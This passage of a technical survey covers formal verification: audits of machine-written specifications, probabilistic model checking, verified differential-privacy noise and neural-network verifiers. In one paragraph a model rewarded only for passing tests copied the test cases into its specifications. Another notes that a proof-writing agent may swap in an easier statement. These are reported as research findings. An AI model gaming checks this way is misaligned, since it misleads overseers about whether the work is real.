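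The same kind of audit suggests that the hidden tests miss many errors. Without any specification, 425 of the agent's fixes passed the tests, but auditors found that 134 of them, nearly a third, differed from the official fix. Some of these may be reasonable alternatives rather than errors. Ma and colleagues report the share as 26.8% because they divide by all 500 issues.

All these audits depend on language models, which make mistakes too. The proofs are also about a translation of each fix, and language models judged whether that translation matched the Python code.

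### How often machine-written specifications are wrong

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had human experts check machine-written specifications. They used models to write specifications and programs for 3,037 puzzles from the programming site LeetCode. Each specification has one version that states what a correct answer is and a second that is a small program that checks a particular answer. The second version runs quickly on test cases, and a proof in Lean shows that both versions agree on every valid input.

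Tests and language-model judges had approved all the puzzles before the researchers fully reviewed 300 of them. They found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the programs correct revealed an error in one more. The total of 22 (7.3%) includes errors in programs as well as in specifications. In nine cases, both versions of a specification contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed was valid even though both were wrong.

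The researchers then trained their own models to write specifications. Experts examined 100 specifications from these models that had passed the automatic checks, and confirmed 90. The other ten were wrong about which inputs the program should accept. Claude Opus 5 did best among the general-purpose models, writing an acceptable specification for 57.7% of the puzzles at the first attempt and for 81.3% within four attempts. The larger of the specially trained models wrote one for 65.7% at the first attempt.

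In one training experiment, the researchers left out the language-model judges and rewarded a model only for passing the test cases. This led to another kind of evasion, in which the model copied the test cases into its specifications. By the end of training, 58.8% of its specifications on the evaluation puzzles passed the tests this way without describing the problem.

LeetCode puzzles are also unusually easy to specify because they have precise descriptions, examples and known solutions. A customer's request for new software often has none of these, so the error rate in ordinary projects is probably higher than the 7% to 10% that remained here after several automatic checks.

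Models seem to do better at writing the invariants and function descriptions inside a program. In *SpecAgent*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents add these to existing C code. On 50 programs from 14 projects, 96.82% of the statements the system wrote were correct (precision), and it found 88.95% of the necessary statements (recall). In a larger test, its statements were enough to prove 604 of 811 properties, compared with 523 for the best competing system.

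Invariants fit well into the loop because a false one makes a proof fail, and the agent can then correct it. The system can also revisit the description of one function when a proof about another fails. But it bases each description on the code itself, so if the code contains a bug, the description may include the bug as intended behaviour. Someone still has to say what the program as a whole is supposed to do.

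### Which costs have fallen

Writing proofs clearly takes less effort than it used to, at least for short lemmas and for proofs that rule out run-time errors. The reduction is less certain for long proofs of functional correctness, because the AI systems in the seL4 experiments completed only about a fifth of the longer ones. There is no comparable evidence that correct specifications have become as easy to write.

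The seL4 team spent half a person-year writing specifications and 11 person-years on the proof. If AI agents reduced the proof work by a factor of 20, to 0.55 person-years, specifications would account for almost half of the combined effort instead of 4%. Reducing the proof work by another factor of 20 would then only halve the total.

This calculation probably underestimates the effort of writing specifications, because people often find mistakes in a specification only while working on the proof, as the seL4 team did. An agent that writes the proof will meet the same difficulties, and it may replace the statement with one that is easier to prove but no longer matches what people wanted. A person then has to review the new statement without having worked through the problem that led to it.

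None of these experiments measured how long such a review takes for a large system. Philipp's 16 hours combine review with other supervision, and cover three modules for which published standards already described the correct behaviour. Kleppmann may be right that specifications are much quicker to write than proofs. To find out whether correct specifications can also be produced quickly, researchers would need to time experts as they review machine-written specifications that contain known errors, and count the errors they find.

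## Systems that behave randomly with known probabilities

The kernels and compilers in the earlier sections make no random choices. Formal verification also works for systems that do, if engineers know the probabilities. They then have to prove how likely an event is, rather than that it always happens.

### A message that may not arrive

Suppose a network loses each message with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and a sender tries up to three times, stopping once a copy arrives. The network loses all three copies with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The statement "the message always arrives" is therefore false, but this calculation proves that the message arrives with probability at least 0.999.

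The system is a Markov chain, which consists of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the system reached its current state. This chain has five states: first attempt, second attempt, third attempt, "arrived" and "given up". It moves from each attempt to "arrived" with probability 0.9. Otherwise it moves to the next attempt or, after the third, to "given up".

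A probabilistic property sets a limit on the probability of an event. Most tools accept a notation like this, where F means "eventually":

P ≥ 0.999 [F arrived]

The proof depends as much on the losses being independent as on the 0.1 probability of loss. If most losses come from a loose cable, all three copies may be lost together, and the probability of arrival could be as low as 0.9. Engineers can model this by adding states for a working and a loose cable, but they have to anticipate the problem.

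### Uncertain probabilities and free choices

Engineers rarely know a loss rate exactly. If they know only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the probability that all three attempts fail is at most 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The guaranteed probability of success drops from 0.999 to 0.992, but the guarantee now covers every loss rate in the range, including one that changes between attempts.

Some events have no known probability. Suppose the sender can use two routes, one that loses messages with probability 0.1 and one with probability 0.2, and nobody can predict which route the software will pick. A Markov decision process can describe this. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and under a fixed policy the process behaves like a Markov chain.

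A guarantee for a Markov decision process has to hold under every policy. Here the worst policy always picks the bad route, so the guarantee is again 0.992. Engineers can model a user, a scheduler or an attacker the same way, without guessing how likely each action is.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a children's board game. The players roll a die to pick fruit from four trees, and one face of the die moves a raven towards the orchard. The players win if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives. They make a decision only when the die shows a basket, which lets them pick any fruit. With the best policy, they win with probability 0.6314.

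Volk and colleagues then let the probability of each face vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 6/36. If the die is as unfavourable as this range allows, the best policy wins with probability 0.4315. If it is as favourable as possible, the probability is 0.7961. The small uncertainty has such a large effect because a game lasts more than 20 rounds on average. For the same reason, a long-running system can perform far worse than a proof based on point estimates indicates.

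### How tools calculate the probabilities

PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers. They treat the probability of success from each state as an unknown and solve the resulting equations. For the three attempts, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ as the probabilities that the message arrives from there on, the equations are:

- x₃ = 0.9
- x₂ = 0.9 + 0.1x₃ = 0.99
- x₁ = 0.9 + 0.1x₂ = 0.999

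With two routes, the tool takes the smaller of two expressions at each attempt. If y is the probability of success from the next attempt, then:

x = min(0.9 + 0.1y, 0.8 + 0.2y)

Equations are most useful when the system can return to an earlier state. If the sender never gives up, each failed attempt returns the system to the same state, so the probability x of eventual delivery satisfies x = 0.9 + 0.1x. The solution is x = 1. The network could in theory lose every copy, but the probability of that is 0.

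Large models have millions of such equations. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), tools most often use value iteration, which starts with a rough guess and improves it in rounds. For the sender that never gives up, the guesses are 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The tool has to stop at some point, and small changes between rounds don't guarantee that it is close to the answer. For example, a machine might succeed with probability 0.0000001 in each step, fail with the same probability, and otherwise stay as it is. It eventually succeeds with probability 0.5, but a tool that stops when a round changes the result by less than a millionth would stop after the first round and report 0.0000001.

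Some variants of value iteration avoid this by guaranteeing the accuracy of the result. The precision setting matters in ordinary models too. When Volk and colleagues relaxed Storm's precision from 0.000001 to 0.1, the result for the board game fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815.

Rounding is another source of error. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) notes that PRISM and Storm store probabilities as 8-byte floating-point numbers, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) reports that both tools can also work with exact fractions. With the default settings, users have to trust the tool's arithmetic.

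### How large the models can be

Memory is usually the first limit, because the number of states multiplies with every added part, just as it does in models without probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that current tools very often list every state and transition in memory. The board game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. A model with 500 million states and the same ratio would have a billion transitions. Each transition needs 8 bytes for its probability and 4 for the number of the next state, so storing them all would take 12 gigabytes. Value iteration needs about 8 gigabytes more for the old and new value of every state. A good desktop computer could hold such a model, although solving it might take many rounds.

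This is fewer than the five billion states in the PaxosLease check described earlier. An ordinary model checker can work with only a record of the states it has visited, but a probabilistic one usually goes through all the transitions again in every round.

Tools can often shrink a model before checking it. For the board game, Storm can store the transitions as a decision diagram with 946 nodes. It can also remove 95% of the states by merging those that behave identically.

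The choice of algorithm can matter more than the number of states. Andriushchenko and colleagues used Storm to reduce a model of an attack on Bitcoin from 11,475 states to 7,551 in under three seconds. They then tried to compute the probability that an event would occur within a time limit. Storm's algorithm had found no answer after two minutes, while another tool, mcsta, took 13 seconds.

*A storm is Coming* (2017) reports that, on a standard set of 380 tasks, Storm solved 361 and PRISM solved 346. The tasks came from PRISM's own benchmark suite, so these success rates may not hold for models that engineers build for new systems.

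### What randomness costs in theory

Complexity theory shows more precisely how much harder probabilities make the problem. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, studied whether a system satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic with probability 1. For systems with choices, this has to be true under every policy. The table compares their results with the classic ones for systems without probabilities:

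| System | Complexity class | Time as the formula grows | Time as the system grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices but no probabilities | PSPACE-complete | Exponential | Linear |
| Markov chain | PSPACE-complete | Exponential | Linear |
| Markov decision process | Complete for doubly exponential time | Doubly exponential | Quadratic |

Chance alone or choices alone therefore leave the problem in the same class. The problem is provably harder when a system has both, whereas the difficulty of SAT is widely believed but unproven. For a formula of length 10, exponential growth means something like 2^10, or 1,024, while doubly exponential growth means something like 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits.

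The extra computation comes from the automaton that represents the formula. In ordinary model checking, this automaton can guess, for example, that a light will stay off from now on. One correct guess is enough to expose a bad run. In a Markov decision process, whether the guess is correct depends on future random events, whose outcomes no policy can use. The tool therefore needs an automaton that makes almost no guesses, which can be exponentially larger. For Markov chains, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis avoid this larger automaton by simplifying the formula step by step while adjusting the chain to match.

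In practice, verification often takes much less time. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* explains that for formulas such as "the message eventually arrives", which have no nested temporal conditions, the time grows linearly with the length of the formula and polynomially with the size of the decision process. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis point out that specifications tend to be short and programs large.

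Volk and colleagues explain that the problem does become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in general, when a policy has to choose actions without full information about the state, like a card player who can't see the other hands. Engineers can still get a worst-case guarantee by assuming that the policy has full information. A policy with more information can do at least as much harm, so the guarantee remains valid, though it may be too pessimistic.

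### Programs that stop with probability 1

One question about programs with unlimited memory is whether they ever stop. A program terminates almost surely if it stops with probability 1, as the sender that never gives up does. In *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, Kaminski and Katoen (2015) proved that deciding whether a program terminates almost surely is harder than the ordinary halting problem. They later published a longer study of such problems with Christoph Matheja.

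The difference lies in what someone would have to check:

- An ordinary program halts if there is a number k such that it stops within k steps.
- A random program terminates almost surely if, for every margin ε above 0, there is a number k such that it stops within k steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

If an ordinary program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough. For a program that makes random choices, a computer can go through all sequences of coin tosses up to some length and confirm, say, that the program halts with probability at least 0.99. To confirm in this way that it halts with probability 1, the computer would have to do the same for 0.999, 0.9999 and so on without end.

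The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. Almost-sure termination is on the second level, one above halting. Even a hypothetical device that could solve every halting problem could not decide almost-sure termination.

Engineers usually want to know whether a program stops on every input. For ordinary programs, that question is already on the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Kaminski and Katoen show that almost-sure termination on every input is on the second level too, so randomness does not add a level to this question. As with halting, proofs about particular programs remain possible.

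Asking whether the average running time is finite for every input makes the problem harder, because that question is on the third level. A program can stop with probability 1 and still have an infinite average running time. For example, suppose a counter starts at 1 and goes up or down by 1 with each toss of a fair coin until it reaches 0. It reaches 0 with probability 1, but the average number of tosses is infinite.

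### Verified random noise at Amazon

In some programs, randomness is what makes the wanted property possible. One example is differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, define its simplest form as follows. Let M be a program that publishes an answer, and let t and t′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. For every set S of possible answers:

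Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less the answer can reveal about one person. A deterministic program that publishes the exact number of people with a genetic mutation can't satisfy the inequality. If one database contains 42 such people and the other 41, the answer "42" has probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and no ε makes 1 less than or equal to e^ε × 0.

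The usual solution is to add random noise. Suppose the program adds a whole number z, positive or negative, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). The true counts c and c′ of the two databases differ by at most 1. For any published answer a, the ratio of its two probabilities is:

e^(−ε|a − c|) / e^(−ε|a − c′|) = e^(ε(|a − c′| − |a − c|)) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

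This proof requires noise with exactly the stated distribution, which is hard to produce. Many programs used floating-point numbers, which leave gaps between the values they can represent. The gaps in the published answers can depend on the true count, so an attacker may be able to rule out some counts. De Medeiros and colleagues cite such attacks on real systems.

The SampCert project avoids floating-point numbers and generates whole-number noise from random bytes. Its more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof cover both the privacy guarantees and the programs that draw the noise. The proofs show that each program produces exactly the intended distribution.

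One building block repeats a random trial until it fails and returns the number of trials. If each trial succeeds with probability t, the program should return n with probability (1 − t)t^(n−1). The sender that never gives up follows the same pattern: with t = 0.1, it needs exactly two attempts with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The proof has three steps:

- If the loop has to stop after n + 1 rounds, the probability of returning n already has the right value.
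- Allowing more rounds doesn't change this value, because there is only one round in which the loop can end with the result n.
- The probabilities for all n add up to 1, so the loop stops with probability 1.

Noise with a bell-shaped distribution was harder. Its privacy proof uses Fourier analysis, which the team could take from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's noise generators in its products. A presentation by Lean's developers identifies AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy as the service that uses them. Amazon has not deployed SampCert's verified programs for answering whole queries, partly because its existing query code is built into a highly optimized database. In Amazon's deployment, the proof therefore covers the code that generates the noise but not the code that decides how much noise to add.

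For deployment, the team translated the generators from Lean into Dafny, another verification language, and from there into Python. The deployed code's guarantees depend on trusting both the translation and the source of random bytes. The proofs assume these bytes are perfectly uniform and independent, which is an approximation because real computers usually produce them with a deterministic algorithm that starts from physical noise. The proofs also don't cover running time, which might reveal something about the noise the generators produce.

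Verification did not make the generators slow. The team proved that two algorithms for the same distribution are correct, so the program can safely switch to whichever is faster. For bell-shaped noise, the program ran more than twice as fast as an implementation by the algorithm's inventors. According to Lean's presentation, it has this advantage over diffprivlib, a different library, but de Medeiros and colleagues found that diffprivlib was faster when the noise was small.

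### Testing when there is no model

All these methods need a model or source code with stated probabilities. If engineers have neither, they can run the system many times and count how often it behaves as required. They can then use mathematical theorems to calculate how far that frequency is likely to be from the true probability, but this does not formally verify the system.

Suppose the system fails with an unknown probability p, and p̂ is the share of failures in n independent runs. Hoeffding's bound says:

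Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ d) ≤ 2e^(−2nd²)

To estimate p within d = 0.01 at 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05. This requires n ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. The number of runs does not depend on how many states the system has, but halving the margin to 0.005 takes four times as many runs.

Engineers use a different calculation to set an upper limit on the rate of rare failures. If the system fails with probability p on each run, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n runs without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million runs without a failure, which take five weeks at one run per second. If one run fails, they need about 4.7 million runs in total.

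A test of this kind can also reject a system that meets its requirement. One line of arithmetic proved that the three-attempt sender fails with probability 0.001, the most the specification allows. To confirm this with a failure-free test, engineers would need about 3,000 runs without a loss, and the sender would pass such a test only 5% of the time.

Physical systems can require an impractical number of tests. In *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, Blohm (2025) warns that simple statistical methods can require an "astronomical" number, and cites Kalra and Paddock's calculation that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no more deadly than human drivers in the United States.

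Checking several properties on the same runs also increases the number of runs needed. If engineers want to be 95% confident about 100 properties at once, the simplest method is to allow each a 0.05% chance of error. After n runs without a failure, this raises the upper limit on each property's failure probability from 3/n to about 7.6/n. The method fails for infinitely many properties, such as "the car never comes closer than d metres" for every possible d. Blohm uses learning theory to cover such families with a single sample. The size of that sample depends on how complex the family is, not on the system.

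Sampling can also supply the probabilities for a model. If engineers send 18,445 test messages and the network loses 10% of them, they can be 95% confident that the true loss rate is between 0.09 and 0.11. With three independent attempts, a message arrives with probability at least 1 − 0.11³, or about 0.9987. The calculation is exact, but this bound holds only with 95% confidence because the loss rate is an estimate.

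Both the estimate from 18,445 runs and the limit of 3/n assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the tests. If engineers measure the network at night and customers use it during the day, the figures may be wrong however many messages the engineers sent. Attackers are a particular problem because they don't choose inputs at random. If one input in a million causes a failure, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

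## Trained neural networks: how they are verified and at what size

A trained neural network with fixed weights is a deterministic function. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple rule to the total. The most common rule is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Networks are hard to verify mainly because there are so many cases to check and because many of their tasks have no written specification.

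### What a verifier has to show

A network verifier takes a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. It must either prove that every input in the region produces an acceptable output or find an input that doesn't.

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper bounds at each step. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats the units separately and they can't both reach 1 at once. The first reaches 1 only if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

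Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit is 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y is never more than 1.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Each case fixes which units are switched off, and the rest of the network is then linear arithmetic. But a network with n undecided units, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others, can have 2^n cases. With 300 undecided units, there could be as many cases as there are settings of the 300-variable logical formula mentioned earlier.

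In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, list this among the main disadvantages of exact methods. A short construction shows how a network can encode a logical formula. Let each input be 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and take the condition "a or b or not c". It fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1, so this unit outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 otherwise:

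ReLU(c − a − b)

With one such unit for every condition, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. Extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the sum can reach 0 would therefore solve SAT quickly.

As with SAT, this applies to the worst case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four tools solved all 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables.

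The number of undecided units often affects how hard a network is to verify more than its size does, because the verifier doesn't have to split on a unit that is on for every input in the region. One set of problems in the competition uses existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### How current tools avoid most of the cases

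The leading tools replace intervals with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the two-unit example, l = −1 and u = 1, so each unit's output is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for the two units gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the property follows without splitting. Lines work better than intervals here because they record how each unit depends on the inputs. Carrying such bounds through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation.

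Sometimes no choice of lines is good enough. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Its highest value is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. The first unit is at most (x + 1)/2. The network subtracts the second unit, so the tool needs a lower bound for it, and ReLU(z) ≥ az is true for any slope a between 0 and 1. The best slope here is 1/4, which gives:

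y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75

This doesn't prove the property, so the tool splits on whether the first unit is on:

- If x ≤ 0, both units are off and y = 0.
- If x > 0, the first unit equals x. With a slope of 1/2 for the second unit, y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

This combination of bounds and splitting is called branch-and-bound. The tool splits a case only when the bounds are too weak to prove the property for that case. For ReLU networks, the method can be complete, meaning that it proves every true property if given enough time.

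α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois, works this way and won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It searches for good slopes automatically, includes the conditions from each split in its bounds, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it can also call a conventional optimization solver. In 2025 the team added a step that discards parts of a region it has already proved safe. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, this can cut running time by more than half for one family of control problems.

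Ladner and colleagues' results also suggest how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 competition, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. On a set of malware classifiers, though, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems, so some useful questions about networks are already easy to answer.

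### What the tools can solve

The organizers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Most teams in 2026 chose a machine with one graphics processor and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Time limits in the main part averaged about 2 minutes and 20 seconds per problem.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, but "solved" includes finding a counterexample. It proved 1,982 properties and showed that 1,182 were false. The table gives its results for some of the sets:

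| What the network does | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies small images (a transformer) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognizes traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
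| Sorts small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Sorts larger images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifies full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall share is 94%, but it falls to 91% without the sentence classifiers, which are tiny and account for nearly a third of all the problems. An engineer with an ordinary collection of problems might see a higher share, because several image sets exclude problems that simple bound propagation could solve.

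Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network but left more than a third of those for the small transformers undecided. Some of the 18 properties allow only one pixel of a photograph to change, so most units probably stay either on or off for every allowed input. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The small transformers were hard to verify even though their designers had made them shallow and replaced one such operation with a simpler one.

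The results also depend on expert users. Teams vote on which problem sets to include and choose the settings for their own tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 sets in the main part. SuperSimple's developer cites the difficulty of configuring leading tools as one reason for entering a simple one.

Writing a competitive verifier may now take less specialist labour. Vibecheck, the runner-up, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers, who also maintain an established verifier, built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

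### How often the verifiers are wrong

Verifiers can have bugs too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, had 955 of these failures because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck had none.

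The organizers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. This exposes a false claim of proof if someone finds a counterexample, but otherwise the false claim can go unnoticed.

The weakness shows in the 200 transformer problems. ACT, ranked tenth overall, reported proofs for all of them, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. It may handle these networks better, or some of its extra 77 proofs may be wrong. Such errors are especially hard to expose here because the designers had removed problems for which they could find counterexamples. ACT had ten failures on other problem sets.

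To test for false proofs, the α,β-CROWN team designed a set of networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods are likely to miss. α,β-CROWN's only failure was on this set. The organizers would eventually like every tool to produce a checkable certificate with each claimed proof.

### The distance to frontier models

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,300 times as many. Companies often keep the sizes of their newest models secret, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as the largest competition network, more than 100,000 times as many as the image classifiers with a few million parameters, and nearly 100 million times as many as the aircraft networks.

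The difference is even greater than these figures suggest. The properties of the 138-million-parameter network concern small changes to individual photographs. A proof that a large model never does something harmful would have to cover a far wider range of inputs. A wider range leaves more units undecided, and loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in every later layer.

### Networks with properties that people can write down

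The Reluplex team tested its method on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for different pieces of advice, such as turning left or right, and the system recommends the one with the lowest score.

All of these numbers have a clear meaning, so engineers can write properties about them. For example, one property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The proof covers every combination of distance, speed and angle that meets those conditions, not just those that someone has tested.

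The Reluplex team's original checks of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. The problems cover four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. In 47 of the problems, the tools found that the network violates the property, so verification also exposed behaviour that the engineers had not wanted.

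Other networks can also have precise specifications, especially when their inputs and outputs are physical or numerical quantities. Some databases use a network to predict where a record is stored, and engineers can require the prediction error to stay within a limit. In a power-grid application, a network proposes how much electricity each generator should produce, and its specification limits how far the proposal may violate the grid's physical constraints. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 problems in a set that includes the database networks, some of which have millions of parameters, and 68 of the 69 power-grid problems.

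### Robustness as a substitute specification

For tasks without a written specification, such as recognizing pedestrians, researchers usually verify something weaker, called robustness. They take a particular image that the network classifies correctly and ask whether small changes could alter the answer. If x* is the original image, y its label and ε the largest change allowed to any colour value, the property is:

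if |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, then score_y(x) ≥ score_j(x) for every other label j

Each colour value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If each may go up or down by 1 or stay the same, a proof covers up to 3^3,072 (more than 10^1,465) versions of the image.

All these versions look the same to a person, though, so a proof about them establishes very little about pedestrians in different clothes, in the rain or half hidden behind a parked car. A network can also be perfectly robust but useless, for example if it answers "pedestrian" for every image.

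Khlaaf and Ryan write that it is hard to define regions and changes that are meaningful in practice, and that the regions researchers use are arbitrary and conservative. They add that nobody can list all the images around which the network's answer should stay constant, because nobody can predict all future inputs. They conclude that it is unclear what safety claim such a proof would support.

Researchers have made some progress with more meaningful changes. One competition set covers small camera movements instead of independent changes to pixels, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements can be as small as 0.01 millimetres, far smaller than the vibration of a moving robot. Another set places a second network in front of the classifier to generate distorted versions of handwritten digits. The verifier then proves that the classifier recognizes every version the generator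 can produce within a certain range. That range can include visible distortions, but the proof is useful only if the generator produces the distortions that occur in reality.

Faster tools can't remove the problem of unpredictable inputs. Researchers can, however, measure how often robustness proofs succeed on typical images. Kaulen used α,β-CROWN to check six image classifiers, each on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All six had been through certified training, a method that makes networks easier to verify. These are the results for two of them, which differ mainly in width:

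| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network is slightly more accurate, but the tool proved robustness for fewer images. The network may not be less robust, since the tool also ran out of time on more than twice as many images. Across all six networks, the tool failed to finish about 5% of the checks. Training for larger changes reduces accuracy much more. Networks trained and tested with changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, instead of 2, classified only about 57% of unchanged images correctly, and the tool proved robustness for about 35% of images.

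The 66.04% figure combines proof with sampling. For each image in that group, the tool proved the property for the whole region. If future images come from the same distribution as the test set, Hoeffding's bound gives the percentage a margin of error of about 1.4 points at 95% confidence. Engineers can't tell from the proofs whether a new image belongs to the robust group, so they would have to run the verifier again or add a separate monitor.

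### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is another method, and it doesn't require examining the network's internals. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far someone can change the original image without changing that answer.

Suppose the noise has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "pedestrian" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. If someone changes the image by a total distance d, the distribution of noisy copies moves by the same distance. The new share of "pedestrian" answers is then at least:

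Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. "Pedestrian" remains the most common answer as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever:

d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The idea resembles the use of noise in differential privacy.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it. Suppose they run the network on 1,000 noisy copies and it answers "pedestrian" every time. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, they can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.997. With σ = 0.25 and colour values scaled between 0 and 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. With 10,000 unanimous runs, it rises only to about 0.86.

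The method works for any network that engineers can run thousands of times, whatever its internal structure, so it can handle much larger networks than branch-and-bound. Two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include a different sampling method for the same reason. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's version scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Smoothing has disadvantages beyond the small chance that the estimate of p is wrong. The guarantee applies to the majority answer over noisy copies of the input, not to the original network's answer. The network also has to recognize objects in noisy images, which can reduce its accuracy. Each certificate requires running the network many times.

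The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, so small changes to many pixels can add up to a large distance. A distance of 0.69 allows every value to change by about three steps out of 255 in an image with 3,072 colour values, but by less than half a step in a photograph with 150,528. Like other robustness proofs, the certificate covers only images close to one given image.

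### When a proof doesn't hold for the running network

Most verifiers reason about an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after each operation, so the network that people actually use is a slightly different function. Szász and colleagues give two examples of how large the effect can be:

- In 8-byte arithmetic that rounds downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1.
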